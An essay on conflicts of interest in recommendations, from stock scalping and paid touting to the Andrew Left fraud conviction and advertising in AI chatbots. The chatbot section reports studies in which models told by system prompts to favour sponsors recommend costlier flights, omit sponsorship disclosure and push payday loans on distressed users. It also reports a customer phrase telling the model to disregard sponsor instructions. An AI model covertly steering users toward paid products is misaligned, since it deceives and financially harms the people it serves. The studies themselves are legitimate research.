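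A lower court had convicted both men of insider dealing, on the theory that the editor's knowledge of his own coming recommendation was inside information. The BGH disagreed, reasoning that information normally comes from outside and that people do not inform themselves of their own plans. This separates scalping, in which the trader causes the order, from front-running, in which someone learns of a client's order and trades ahead of it. The BGH quashed these convictions and, because prosecutors had not charged the men with manipulation, sent the case back for a new trial.

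In the BGH's view, an adviser who recommends a share implies that the aim is not to move the price for personal gain. If that is false, the recommendation is a deception even if an expert would agree with it. The editor said he had been convinced of the shares' potential, but the judges considered this irrelevant because that belief wasn't why he had recommended the shares. They inferred his real purpose from the plan and from how quickly he sold everything.

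Both courts disregarded sincere belief, but they handled motive differently. The BGH was willing to determine the editor's purpose, whereas the Supreme Court thought judges shouldn't have to. This is probably partly because the German defendants faced a criminal penalty, which requires more proof than an order to disclose. The American approach is easier to apply when nobody can establish an adviser's motives, as might be the case with a machine.

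### Three hard cases

An adviser who buys a share, recommends it and keeps it is not scalping, even if they never mention owning it. According to Cox's letter, the SEC's position at the time was that advisers had to reveal a holding only if they intended to trade it for a short-term profit. The European definition also seems not to apply, because the adviser has not profited from the price move.

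That is usually the right result, since a long-term holder gains only if the advice turns out well. But some people can profit from a high price without selling. Suppose a fund manager's bonus depends on the fund's value on 31 December, and the manager praises its largest holding on 20 December. If investors believe the praise and the price is still higher on 31 December as a result, the manager gets a larger bonus even though the fund has sold nothing.

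**An adviser who sells months later.** The order the SEC sought in *Capital Gains* covered sales "within a very short period" after the recommendation. The European definition has no time limit, but it requires the profit to come from the opinion's effect on the price. That effect often fades, as it did after recommendations on *Mad Money*, so a late seller may gain little from it.

A sale made after the recommendations have stopped can still be part of a scalping scheme. The BGH (2013) upheld convictions in a case where a company's shares rose from €2.10 to €18.10 during a month of coordinated recommendations in 2006, then fell to €2.92 within about two weeks. The defendants made some of their sales after the campaign had ended. One of them had published nothing himself, but had helped plan the scheme and supplied the shares. The BGH held him responsible for the others' recommendations,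 because otherwise people could evade the ban by having one person own the shares and another recommend them.

In less extreme cases, the longer an adviser waits to sell, the harder it is to show that the recommendation contributed to the profit. A late sale can also be wrong if the adviser doesn't withdraw the recommendation. If an adviser recommends a share in January, then loses faith in it and sells in June, but leaves the recommendation on a website, readers may keep holding the share because of advice the adviser no longer follows. This resembles what Ridgely did, and scalping rules don't deal with it well.

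An adviser can sincerely believe a recommendation and still sell the share soon afterwards. Someone who thinks a $12 share is worth $15 gives up $3 by selling, but a quick profit can be more attractive than a larger, slower one. In one of the German trades, the editor bought at 11:42, recommended the share at 11:43 and sold at 12:53, for a gain of 29.6%. He could then use the money again, and an adviser who believed the recommendation might reasonably do the same.

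*Capital Gains* requires a fiduciary who scalps to tell clients. The European regulation treats anyone who scalps through the media without proper disclosure as manipulating the market. Harlan would have asked what harm scalping does. If the adviser has only one good idea, it may do very little, because readers who pay $12 for a share worth $15 still gain $3 a share.

But most advisers have several ideas to choose from. Suppose an adviser sincerely believes that two companies, one large and one small, are undervalued, and is right about both. Recommending either one moves its price about as much as Cramer's recommendations moved the prices of companies that size.

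| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting value, compared with today's price | +20% | +5% |
| Price jump after a recommendation | +1% | +7% |
| Gain for an adviser who buys first and sells at once | +1% | +7% |
| Eventual result for a reader who buys after the jump | +19% | −2% |

An adviser who planned to hold the shares would recommend the large company, and readers would do well, but one who plans to sell within the hour makes more money by recommending the small one. Readers who follow that advice will lose money even if everything the adviser says about the small company is true.

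## Being paid to recommend: from stock touts to sponsored chatbots

An adviser can also have a reason to recommend the wrong company without owning its shares. Suppose the small company in the last example pays the adviser $10,000 to praise it. The adviser keeps the money whether the share price jumps 7% the next morning or doesn't move. Recommending something for undisclosed payment is called touting.

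A tout is paid by whoever wanted the recommendation made, whereas a scalper profits from the audience's reaction. In the profit formula, the tout's payment would be a fixed sum added at the end, independent of p1 and v. Touting can therefore happen in markets where scalping is hardly possible. Few people could make money by booking a hotel room, praising the hotel and reselling the room, but a hotel can pay any travel writer to praise it.

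The two practices can overlap. A promoter who takes the fee in shares, and sells them once readers start buying, is doing both.

### Bought articles and Section 17(b)

In April 1932 Fiorello La Guardia, then a congressman from New York, gave a Senate committee evidence that a publicist named A. Newton Plummer had paid financial journalists during the 1920s to write favourably about particular shares. The payments came to about $286,000. Readers took the articles for ordinary reporting.

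Congress responded the following year with Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933. According to the House committee's report, the section was aimed at tip sheets and at articles whose seemingly unbiased opinions were "bought and paid for". The section applies to anyone who circulates a description of a security in return for payment from the company that issued it, an underwriter (a firm that sells new securities to the public) or a dealer. That person must disclose the payment and its amount, even if the money has not yet arrived.

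Unlike the rule in *Capital Gains*, this one does not depend on a duty of loyalty, so it applies to a journalist or a celebrity as much as to an investment adviser. Even an accurate and sincere description can break the law. But the section is narrower in that it covers only certain payers. A hedge fund that pays a blogger to attack a company it has sold short seems to fall outside its wording.

Knowing the amount helps the reader judge how much the payment might have influenced the writer. Most people would discount an article more if they knew its author had received $50,000 for it than if the author had received a free lunch.

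In *SEC v. Torr* (1936), an early case about paid recommendations, a federal court in New York temporarily stopped a group of promoters from recommending shares in the Trans-Lux company while hiding that they were paid to do so. An appeals court reversed the order the next year on other grounds. Justice Goldberg later cited the case in *Capital Gains*.

In the best-known recent case, the crypto company EthereumMax paid Kim Kardashian $250,000 in June 2021 for an Instagram post promoting its EMAX token. The post ended with the hashtag "#ad" but did not say how much she was paid. The SEC treated the token as a security and charged her over the omission. In October 2022 she agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying them. About $260,000 was the fee plus interest, and $1 million was a penalty. She also agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years.

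The "#ad" label on Kardashian's post was no defence because Section 17(b) requires promoters to disclose how much they were paid. The SEC did not have to show that the post moved the token's price, that anyone lost money or that Kardashian disliked the token.

### The looser rule for ordinary products

The hashtag would probably have been enough if Kardashian had been promoting shampoo. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, oversees endorsements of ordinary products. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive business practices to them.

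Under the Guides, an endorser must disclose any connection to the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would expect it. The connection can be a fee, a free product, a job or a family tie. The disclosure has to be hard to miss and easy to understand. It must include enough about the connection for people to judge its significance, but it need not give the amount or every detail of the deal.

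The FTC has applied the same principle to rankings. In 2020 the student loan website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle charges that it had sold places in rankings it called objective. Selling rankings is closer to what a chatbot might do than Kardashian's post is, because users ask chatbots to compare products and expect honest comparisons.

### What chatbot companies say they do

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It is also expanding them to 31 European markets, the advertising trade body IPA reports in *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's reach at 1.2 billion people a week, but only those on the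 free plan and the cheap "Go" plan see ads.

The usual ad is a labelled box below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad shown with its answer. OpenAI chooses among eligible ads partly by relevance and partly by advertisers' bids. It does not place ads near conversations about health or politics.

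If this description is accurate, advertisers can't buy a sentence in an answer, and the model can't promote the product in an ad it can't see. The main weakness is that outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for it. Even with this separation, OpenAI has a conflict of interest. Its ad system picks ads to match the conversation, so the company could earn more from answers that drift towards things people buy. OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue, and none of its published rules suggests that it trains ChatGPT to steer answers that way.

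Shopping commissions created a more direct conflict. From 26 January 2026, merchants using Shopify were to pay OpenAI 4% of each sale made through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. OpenAI described its shopping results as unsponsored. But Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales* quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT considered price, quality, availability and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" when ranking merchants that sold the same product.

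Suppose two shops sell the same shoes for $100 and only one has Instant Checkout. OpenAI earns $4 if the customer buys from that shop through ChatGPT, and nothing if they buy from the other. OpenAI's stated reason for the ranking was to improve the user's experience, and paying without leaving the chat probably is convenient. As with Schwarzmann's newsletter, a good motive and a profitable one favored the same recommendation, and nobody outside the company could tell which one decided the ranking. This conflict may have mostly gone away. *ChatGPT merchant fees*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, reports that OpenAI moved away from the first version of Instant Checkout in March 2026 and lets merchants use their own checkouts.

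In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adjusts an ad's wording to fit the user's conversation.

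According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025, and to eleven more countries by that December. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads.

### Telling a model to favour sponsors

Many businesses also run their own assistants on top of somebody else's language model. A travel site, for instance, can use a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, to tell the model how to treat customers. The site can promote a sponsor through that prompt, without a separate ad system.

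In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to act as the assistant on a flight-booking site and to give priority to three sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model had to suggest one of two similar flights, either a sponsor's at $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's at $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting.

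Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers with prestigious jobs, such as neurosurgery, and 49% of those with jobs such as warehouse work.

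In a second experiment, the customer named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight anyway in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But on average, models failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the other one, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

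A model that mentions a sponsor's product, describes it accurately and doesn't disclose the payment is doing more or less what Plummer's journalists did. But the models had been told to give priority to sponsors, so I think the experiment largely measured obedience rather than a tendency to tout. That makes little difference to the customer, who can't see the instruction and pays twice as much either way.

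There is decent evidence that the models respond much more to the instruction than to the money behind it, though a human salesperson would probably be more sensitive to the money than they are. Wu and colleagues told some models that the site would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%, and found that its size had no consistent effect. Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

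### The replication, and a sentence that helps

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 with twelve models. Ten were open models, which anyone can download and run, and two were OpenAI models from the original study. Each model ran each task 100 times. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it in 61% of trials and GPT-4o in 45%. All ten open models recommended it more often to the better-off customers, as in the original study.

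The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because another language model graded the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three different models grade the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the grader. The rates for hidden sponsorship varied even more, at about a third of the replies for two graders and only 5% for the other. The finding that models often favour sponsors therefore looks solid, but the finding that they usually conceal the sponsorship is less certain.

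Maier and colleagues also tried something new. They added a short request to the customer's message and measured how often the model still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the customer | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
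| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A customer who knows to add one sentence asking for a table can apparently undo most of the sponsor's influence. On GPT-4o, that request eliminated sponsored recommendations, while an instruction in the site's system prompt to act only in the customer's interest reduced them from 45% to 26%.

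The study's title overstates the table's role, though. The most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a table on its own. A model picking the cheaper of two flights when the customer asks for the cheapest is not very surprising. Such an instruction would be less useful for choosing a mattress or a pension, where customers want advice because they don't know what to ask for.

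### Harmful products

The most worrying results concern payday loans, short-term loans that are very expensive. Wu and colleagues told each model to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in no more than 1% of trials.

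Following the instruction is a weaker excuse here, because the instruction let the model stay silent whenever a loan would not help. Claude's results show that a model can do this.

In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 out of 1,000. These figures come from a search for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would also have counted. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the figures by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, but only a very large error would change the overall result.

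Maier and colleagues argue that a clever request won't protect this user, because someone in financial distress can't shop around. That seems plausible, but they tested such requests only on flights. A request to list every way of borrowing the money, with the total cost of each, might help a desperate borrower a great deal. Such a borrower is unlikely to think of it, though, so the protection has to come from the model or the business that runs it.

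The two studies show what a business can get many models to do by adding a sentence or two to a system prompt. Neither study tested the models that the largest American AI companies were selling at the end of 2026, which may behave better or worse. The experiments also differ from ads in ChatGPT, where, according to OpenAI, the model never receives the sponsor's instruction.

### When the payment shapes the wording

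Congress wrote Section 17(b) with paid articles in mind. The payment was for the whole article, so a notice at the top could apply to all of it. Whether a "Sponsored" label can do the same in a chatbot depends on which words the payment affected.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a label would work. The model first writes an answer without knowing about any ads. An auction then determines which ads to insert between the sentences, and the system marks each one. Advertisers write their ads in advance, so the platform can check them. The original sentences don't change, so a reader who skips the marked text gets the answer they would have received if nobody had paid.

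Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, propose that advertisers compete for "strength levels" that determine how strongly a chatbot promotes their product. In one example, a user asks for spicy food. At low strength, the chatbot discusses Thai and Sichuan cooking and names a restaurant for each. At high strength, it calls the Thai restaurant the best choice "hands down" and leaves the Sichuan one out.

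The system chooses the levels that maximise the advertisers' value plus the user's satisfaction. Answers pushy enough to annoy people reduce the user's part of that total, but the system can still choose them if the advertisers gain more than the user loses. If stronger wording is worth 5 points to the restaurant and lowers the user's satisfaction by 3, the total rises by 2 and the system uses the stronger wording.

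A label beside the Thai restaurant's name would be the same in both versions of the answer. The user would learn from it that the restaurant had paid, but not that the payment had produced the superlatives or removed a competitor. Deleting the restaurant's name would not restore the answer the user would have received without the payment. The label could even make things worse by leading users to assume that everything without a label is impartial.

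Wording also seems to affect people's choices much more than placement does. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, people chose one 26.8% of the time. This rose to 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, and was still 55.5% when the sponsored books were also labelled and people had been warned.

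For securities, a "Sponsored" label fairly clearly does not satisfy the old rule. If a company pays a chatbot's operator to have its shares recommended, the operator must also disclose the amount, which is the same reason "#ad" wasn't enough for Kardashian.

For ordinary products, a label is probably enough when it covers all the text the payment affected. A Sponsored Agent can meet this condition because the whole conversation is an ad, and users can treat it as they would a salesperson. A label on one product in a comparison is probably not enough if the payment shaped the comparison. The FTC's 2015 policy, which Xu and colleagues quote, treats advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is "independent, impartial". A user who sees one labelled flight in an otherwise ordinary answer could easily believe the rest of the answer is independent and impartial.

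Disclosing the amount might not help much with chatbots either. Followers can judge from a $250,000 fee how tempted a celebrity was, but the models in the flight experiments hardly reacted to the size of the commission, though a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning to raise revenue might well learn to push hardest where the commission was highest. Customers in those experiments would have learned more from a plain description of the system prompt, such as "This site earns extra from three airlines and has told its assistant to favour them."

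## Commentators who owe no duty of loyalty: opinion, half-truth and the Andrew Left case

Many people who move share prices are neither paid promoters nor investment advisers. A newspaper columnist or a trader with a large following on X has readers rather than clients, and may never have promised them anything. If they praise a share they are about to sell, Section 17(b) and *Capital Gains* probably don't apply. American courts have relied instead on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities.

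The rule covers "any person" and forbids both false statements and half-truths, which are accurate but mislead because of what they leave out. "I own this share" is a half-truth if the speaker has already told a broker to sell it this afternoon.

### A columnist's quick profit

In 1969 Alex Campbell wrote four or five financial columns a week for the Los Angeles Herald-Examiner. That June he praised a small company called American Systems, two days after buying 5,000 of its shares directly from the company. He paid $2 a share when buyers in the market were offering about $3.63. The day after the column appeared, he sold 2,000 shares at $5, which recovered the $10,000 he had paid and left him with 3,000 shares.

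Campbell had done this before. Over two years he had bought shares in 21 companies shortly before his columns about them came out. He profited on 21 of the 22 sales he made within five days of a column.

Campbell's column on American Systems contained errors, but nobody claimed that he knew about them. A federal appeals court still allowed a lawsuit against him to go ahead, in *Richard L. Zweig and Muriel Bruno, Appellants, v. the Hearst Corporation* (Goodwin, 1979). Judge Goodwin accepted that Campbell was not a fiduciary and that columnists ordinarily needn't disclose their finances. But because Campbell had encouraged people to buy the shares while intending to profit from their buying, he had to tell them that he owned shares and meant to sell them quickly. He also had to disclose that a journal he partly owned regularly reprinted his columns as advertisements.

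Goodwin added that the shares might not have mattered if Campbell had only reported news, such as the discovery of a mineral deposit. But readers of glowing praise need to know how objective the author is.

Zweig and Bruno had not relied on the column. They owned two thirds of a company that had already agreed to merge with American Systems in exchange for $1.8 million of its shares, valued at the market price just before the deal closed. According to their expert, the column raised that price from $3.25 to $4.35. The contract set a minimum price of $3.33, so without the column their company would have received about 540,000 shares, or 52% of the merged business, instead of about 414,000, or 45%. Judge Ely, dissenting, called Campbell's alleged conduct reprehensible but thought it couldn't have deceived people who had committed themselves months earlier.

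The decision is a weaker precedent than it looks. The court decided only whether the case could go to trial, so it assumed that Campbell had planned to sell into the rise. Goodwin also cited the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer and traded on takeover plans he saw there. The Supreme Court overturned that conviction the following year. It held that silence is fraud only when the person has a duty to speak, and that knowing something the market doesn't know does not by itself create that duty.

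### What an opinion implies

Three later Supreme Court decisions determine much of what a commentator can leave out.

*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) made it harder to treat publishers as investment advisers. Christopher Lowe had lost his registration after several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money, but he kept publishing newsletters. The Court let him continue because the Investment Advisers Act exempts genuine publications that give the same impersonal advice to everybody. The Court described the exemption as covering disinterested commentary, so a newsletter that its publisher uses for scalping might not qualify.

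In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. For example, a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer may be misleading investors, who would assume that somebody had checked.

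In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the half-truth part of Rule 10b-5. Macquarie Infrastructure, which stored heavy fuel oil, had not warned investors about shipping rules that would reduce demand for it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child admitting only that he had dessert. The Court left open whether silence could violate the rule's other parts, which ban fraudulent schemes and practices.

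Under these decisions, a commentator who says only "this share is worth $165" has made no statement about their own trading. Adding "we are buying this share" would be such a statement, and most readers would assume from it that the commentator was not about to sell.

### Stock tips on social media

The SEC brought cases against online commentators long before *Macquarie*. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's claims against Yun Soo Oh Park, who sold stock tips online as "Tokyo Joe". The SEC alleged that he told subscribers to buy shares he was planning to sell to them. Park later settled.

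Steven Gallagher had followers on Twitter (now X) but no subscribers. The SEC (2021) alleged that he posted thousands of tweets urging people to buy shares he had secretly accumulated, and kept recommending them while he sold. A New York judge refused Gallagher's request to dismiss the case, ruling that someone who recommends shares in public has a duty to "tell the whole truth" (Perera, 2023, *Twitter User Can't Nix SEC Suit Over Penny Stock Ploy*). In September 2025 a jury found him liable for fraud on all 31 stocks in the case (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Penny Stock Promoter 'Alexander Delarge' Liable to SEC for Fraud*). The judge has since refused him a new trial (Law360, *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*).

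Gallagher also pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case, and the Justice Department's *Ohio-Based Stock Trader Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud* describes him spreading false information about at least one of the stocks, so he is not a clear example of someone who told only half-truths.

In October 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, revived criminal charges against a group of social-media traders in *United States v. Constantinescu*. Prosecutors accused the group of misleading followers about the group's own trades to get them to buy shares. One of them, John Rybarczyk, had more than 267,000 Twitter followers, according to a related SEC complaint (2023).

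### The case against Andrew Left

On 1 June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left of securities fraud on 13 of 17 counts. Left ran Citron Research, which published short, blunt opinions about companies on its website and on X, and he often appeared on business television. He had won a following with early warnings about the property developer China Evergrande in 2012 and the drug company Valeant in 2015, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026).

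The Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* puts Andrew Left's profits from the scheme at $21 million or more between March 2018 and October 2023. Left took a position, published a view and closed the position once the price moved. He sometimes bet on a rise and sometimes on a fall, often using options that expired within days. He also placed limit orders, which trade automatically once the price reaches a set level, and he often set those levels far from the target prices he gave the public.

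In *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), the law firm Fenwick describes how Left might predict that a share would fall by half over the coming months, while placing orders to cover his short position within hours after a modest fall. Fenwick considers the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller that focused on trading rather than on false research. Regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised for fraud.

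Some of the evidence involved false statements, but they were about Left's own trading. Prosecutors said that he bet against the streaming company Roku early on 8 January 2019, called it "uninvestible" at 9:41 a.m., and then claimed to be "watching ROKU from the side". They put his profit that day at $700,000. Another time, he told CNBC viewers that he had covered only a "small size" of his position in a company he called a fraud, although he had closed most of it earlier that day.

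Prosecutors also accused Left of hiding his dealings with hedge funds. In the original indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*, they alleged that he had fabricated invoices and sent payments through a third party. They also charged him with lying to investigators about these dealings, but that charge was gone when the trial began. The jury received an old verdict form that still listed it, and Left's lawyer asked for a mistrial.

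Institutional Investor reported on 25 August 2026 that Left's sentencing was set for 31 August and that he intended to appeal afterwards. The most serious count carries up to 25 years in prison.

### The Nvidia trade

One morning in November 2018, Left wrote to a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money". He suggested using the best ideas from other analysts' notes to argue that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen too far. Later that morning he bet that the shares would rise, partly through call options, which gave him the right to buy shares at a fixed price until the options expired three days later.

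Citron then tweeted "Citron buys $NVDA" and added, "We see $165 before we see $120." Nvidia was trading at about $143.64. In less than two hours, Left sold everything he had bought before the tweet, while the price was between $150 and $151, and made at least $960,000. The price reached $154 that day and was back at $144 the next.

Left sold after Nvidia's share price had risen about a third of the way to his $165 target. In the profit formula his a was 1, so his profit no longer depended on whether the price reached that target.

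Short-dated options are well suited to a trader who plans to sell quickly, such as one betting on the reaction to their own tweet. Suppose an option to buy a share at $145 costs $2. If the share jumps to $150.50 before the option expires, the option is worth at least $5.50, and the trader has nearly tripled their money. Someone who bought the share itself would be up by less than 5%. But if the share takes three months to reach $165, the option will have expired long before then, perhaps worthless, which makes it a poor way to bet on a slow rise.

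Left's tweet was not necessarily insincere, however. Let q be the chance that the price reaches $165 before $120. A trader who holds until one of these happens can expect to sell, on average, at:

165q + 120(1 − q) = 120 + 45q

This is more than $143.64 if q is above 52.5%, and less than $150.50 if q is below 67.8%. A trader who put the chance at 60% would value the share at $147. They would be right to buy it at $143.64 and sell it two hours later at $150.50, and could still have made the prediction sincerely. Nvidia later reached $165 without first falling to $120.

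By the same arithmetic, the prediction contained little information. If the price were equally likely to go up or down at every step, it would still reach $165 before $120 in 52.5% of cases. Readers probably paid more attention to the first sentence, where they learned that a well-known sceptic was putting money into Nvidia.

It's unclear how much of the rise Left caused. He said after the verdict that he couldn't conceivably have moved the shares of such huge companies. Nvidia rose nearly 5% before he sold. Cramer's recommendations lifted the largest companies by an average of only 0.67%, so other news or a general rebound may have contributed to Nvidia's rise. But Left's private messages suggest that he expected a reaction. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* quotes him boasting that it was like "taking candy from a baby".

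### "May" and "will"

Citron told readers in a disclaimer that Left might trade at any time and had no duty to update them. The jury asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial. Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, summarised the prosecution's reply for Institutional Investor: Left said he "may" trade when he knew he would, so he should have said "will".

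This is a strong argument. Any shareholder may sell at any time, so readers learn almost nothing from "may." The word also suggests that the decision is still open. If a restaurant puts peanuts in every dish, a sign that its food "may contain nuts" is accurate but misleading.

Prosecutors also argued that by announcing his position, Left implied that his incentives matched his advice. Readers who saw "Citron buys" could reasonably think that he had skin in the game and would lose money if he was wrong about Nvidia. That is barely true of a trader who plans to sell within two hours, so Left's plan to sell largely removed this reason to trust him.

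### The defence

Left testified that he never wrote anything he didn't believe, and that no law sets how long a trader must hold a position after commenting on it. He is right about the holding period, but prosecutors objected to the quick sale combined with what he had told people. He could have sold just as quickly if he had announced it, or perhaps if he had never mentioned his position.

The Miami Herald reported that he also wrote, "There were no false statements." That fairly describes the Nvidia tweet but not the Roku and CNBC statements, if the prosecutors' account of them is accurate.

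Before the trial, his lawyers argued that punishing someone for not revealing their trading plans amounts to compelled speech, which the First Amendment allows only in narrow circumstances. They also argued that nobody had lost any property, because readers who bought shares received them and readers who sold shares received the money. The trial court rejected both arguments.

The compelled-speech argument would be more convincing if every commentator had to publish their trades. A rule against half-truths applies only to people who choose to say something that would mislead without the missing fact. The awkward consequence is that a commentator who honestly states a trading position risks telling a half-truth, while one who hides it altogether may be able to claim that they merely stayed silent. *Zweig* would require disclosure from someone like Campbell, but it is uncertain how much of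 that ruling still holds after *Macquarie*.

Left's most promising ground for appeal may be Judge Virginia Phillips's jury instructions, which used the idea of a half-truth from *Omnicare*. Carson Block, whose firm Muddy Waters has an interest in the outcome, told Institutional Investor that this was a mistake. Omnicare was selling shares to the public, and the statement at issue was in the registration statement it filed with the SEC. Citron had not issued any shares and owed its followers no fiduciary duty.

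Block is right about the difference, but it matters little because Rule 10b-5 has its own ban on half-truths, in nearly the same words, and applies to everybody. A better objection is that *Omnicare* was about the basis of an opinion. Investors who read that a company believes its contracts are lawful will assume that it has checked. By the same logic, readers of a $165 target can assume that Left had reasons for it, but not that he would hold the shares until they reached that price. This objection is strong for the target price but weak for "Citron buys", which was a statement about what Left was doing.

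Lawyers also disagree about which readers matter. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026), whose lead author helped prosecute the Constantinescu case, describes two tests for whether an omitted fact is material. Under one, a reasonable investor must care about the fact, given everything else publicly known. Under the other, the fact must be one that could influence the people the speaker was addressing. A hedge fund manager probably assumes that activist short sellers close their positions early and would learn little from being told, but a private investor who follows Citron on X may not know this. The Los Angeles jury received a blend of the two tests, so the verdict doesn't show which is correct.

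### Whether useful research will stop

Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". This could leave more frauds undiscovered, since bets against companies pay for research that few others would do. Dorsey's impression from the trial was that the government simply dislikes traders taking a large position, publishing research and quickly closing the position. Some investors who fund activist short sellers are waiting for the result of an appeal before deciding whether to continue.

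The fear is understandable, particularly because dozens of other short sellers received subpoenas in the same wider investigation, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. Someone who could go to prison may well stop publishing even if they expect to win in court. But if the rule only requires traders who announce a position to also reveal a plan to close it, they can comply by adding a sentence.

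Several have done so. After Left's indictment, Muddy Waters added "possibly all" to its warning about covering early. Block calls this the "Left Disclosure", partly as a protest. Kerrisdale Capital, another short-selling firm, wrote that it used to think it was free to trade as long as it published nothing misleading and said whether it was long or short. It now tells readers to assume that it has shorted "lots and lots" of a company's shares just before publishing and will buy back lots and lots just afterwards.

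Kerrisdale was being sarcastic, but its new disclaimer is much more informative than one that uses "may". Readers can no longer take the firm's short position as a sign that it will lose money if the share price recovers next month. But neither firm tells readers the price at which it will cover, and Left's exit prices were a large part of the case against him.

### Where advocacy becomes deception

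A commentator can be biased, own the share, exaggerate its prospects and sell early without deceiving anyone about their trading. The clearest sign of deception in Left's case was that his public statements conflicted with orders he had already placed. Variations on the Nvidia trade show the limits of this idea. In each, the trader has bought shares at $143.64 and sincerely thinks they are worth $165.

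| What the trader tells readers | What the trader does | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| "We own Nvidia, which is worth $165, but we'll sell if it reaches $150 today." | Has already placed an order to sell at $150 | No |
| "We own Nvidia, which is worth $165." | Has already placed an order to sell at $150 | Yes, because readers will assume that the trader is waiting for something like $165 |
| "We own Nvidia, which is worth $165." | Has no plan to sell, but changes their mind when the price jumps to $150 | No, though readers may deserve an update |
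| "Nvidia is worth $165." | Has already placed an order to sell at $150 | Disputed: probably yes under *Zweig*, but possibly mere silence under *Macquarie* |

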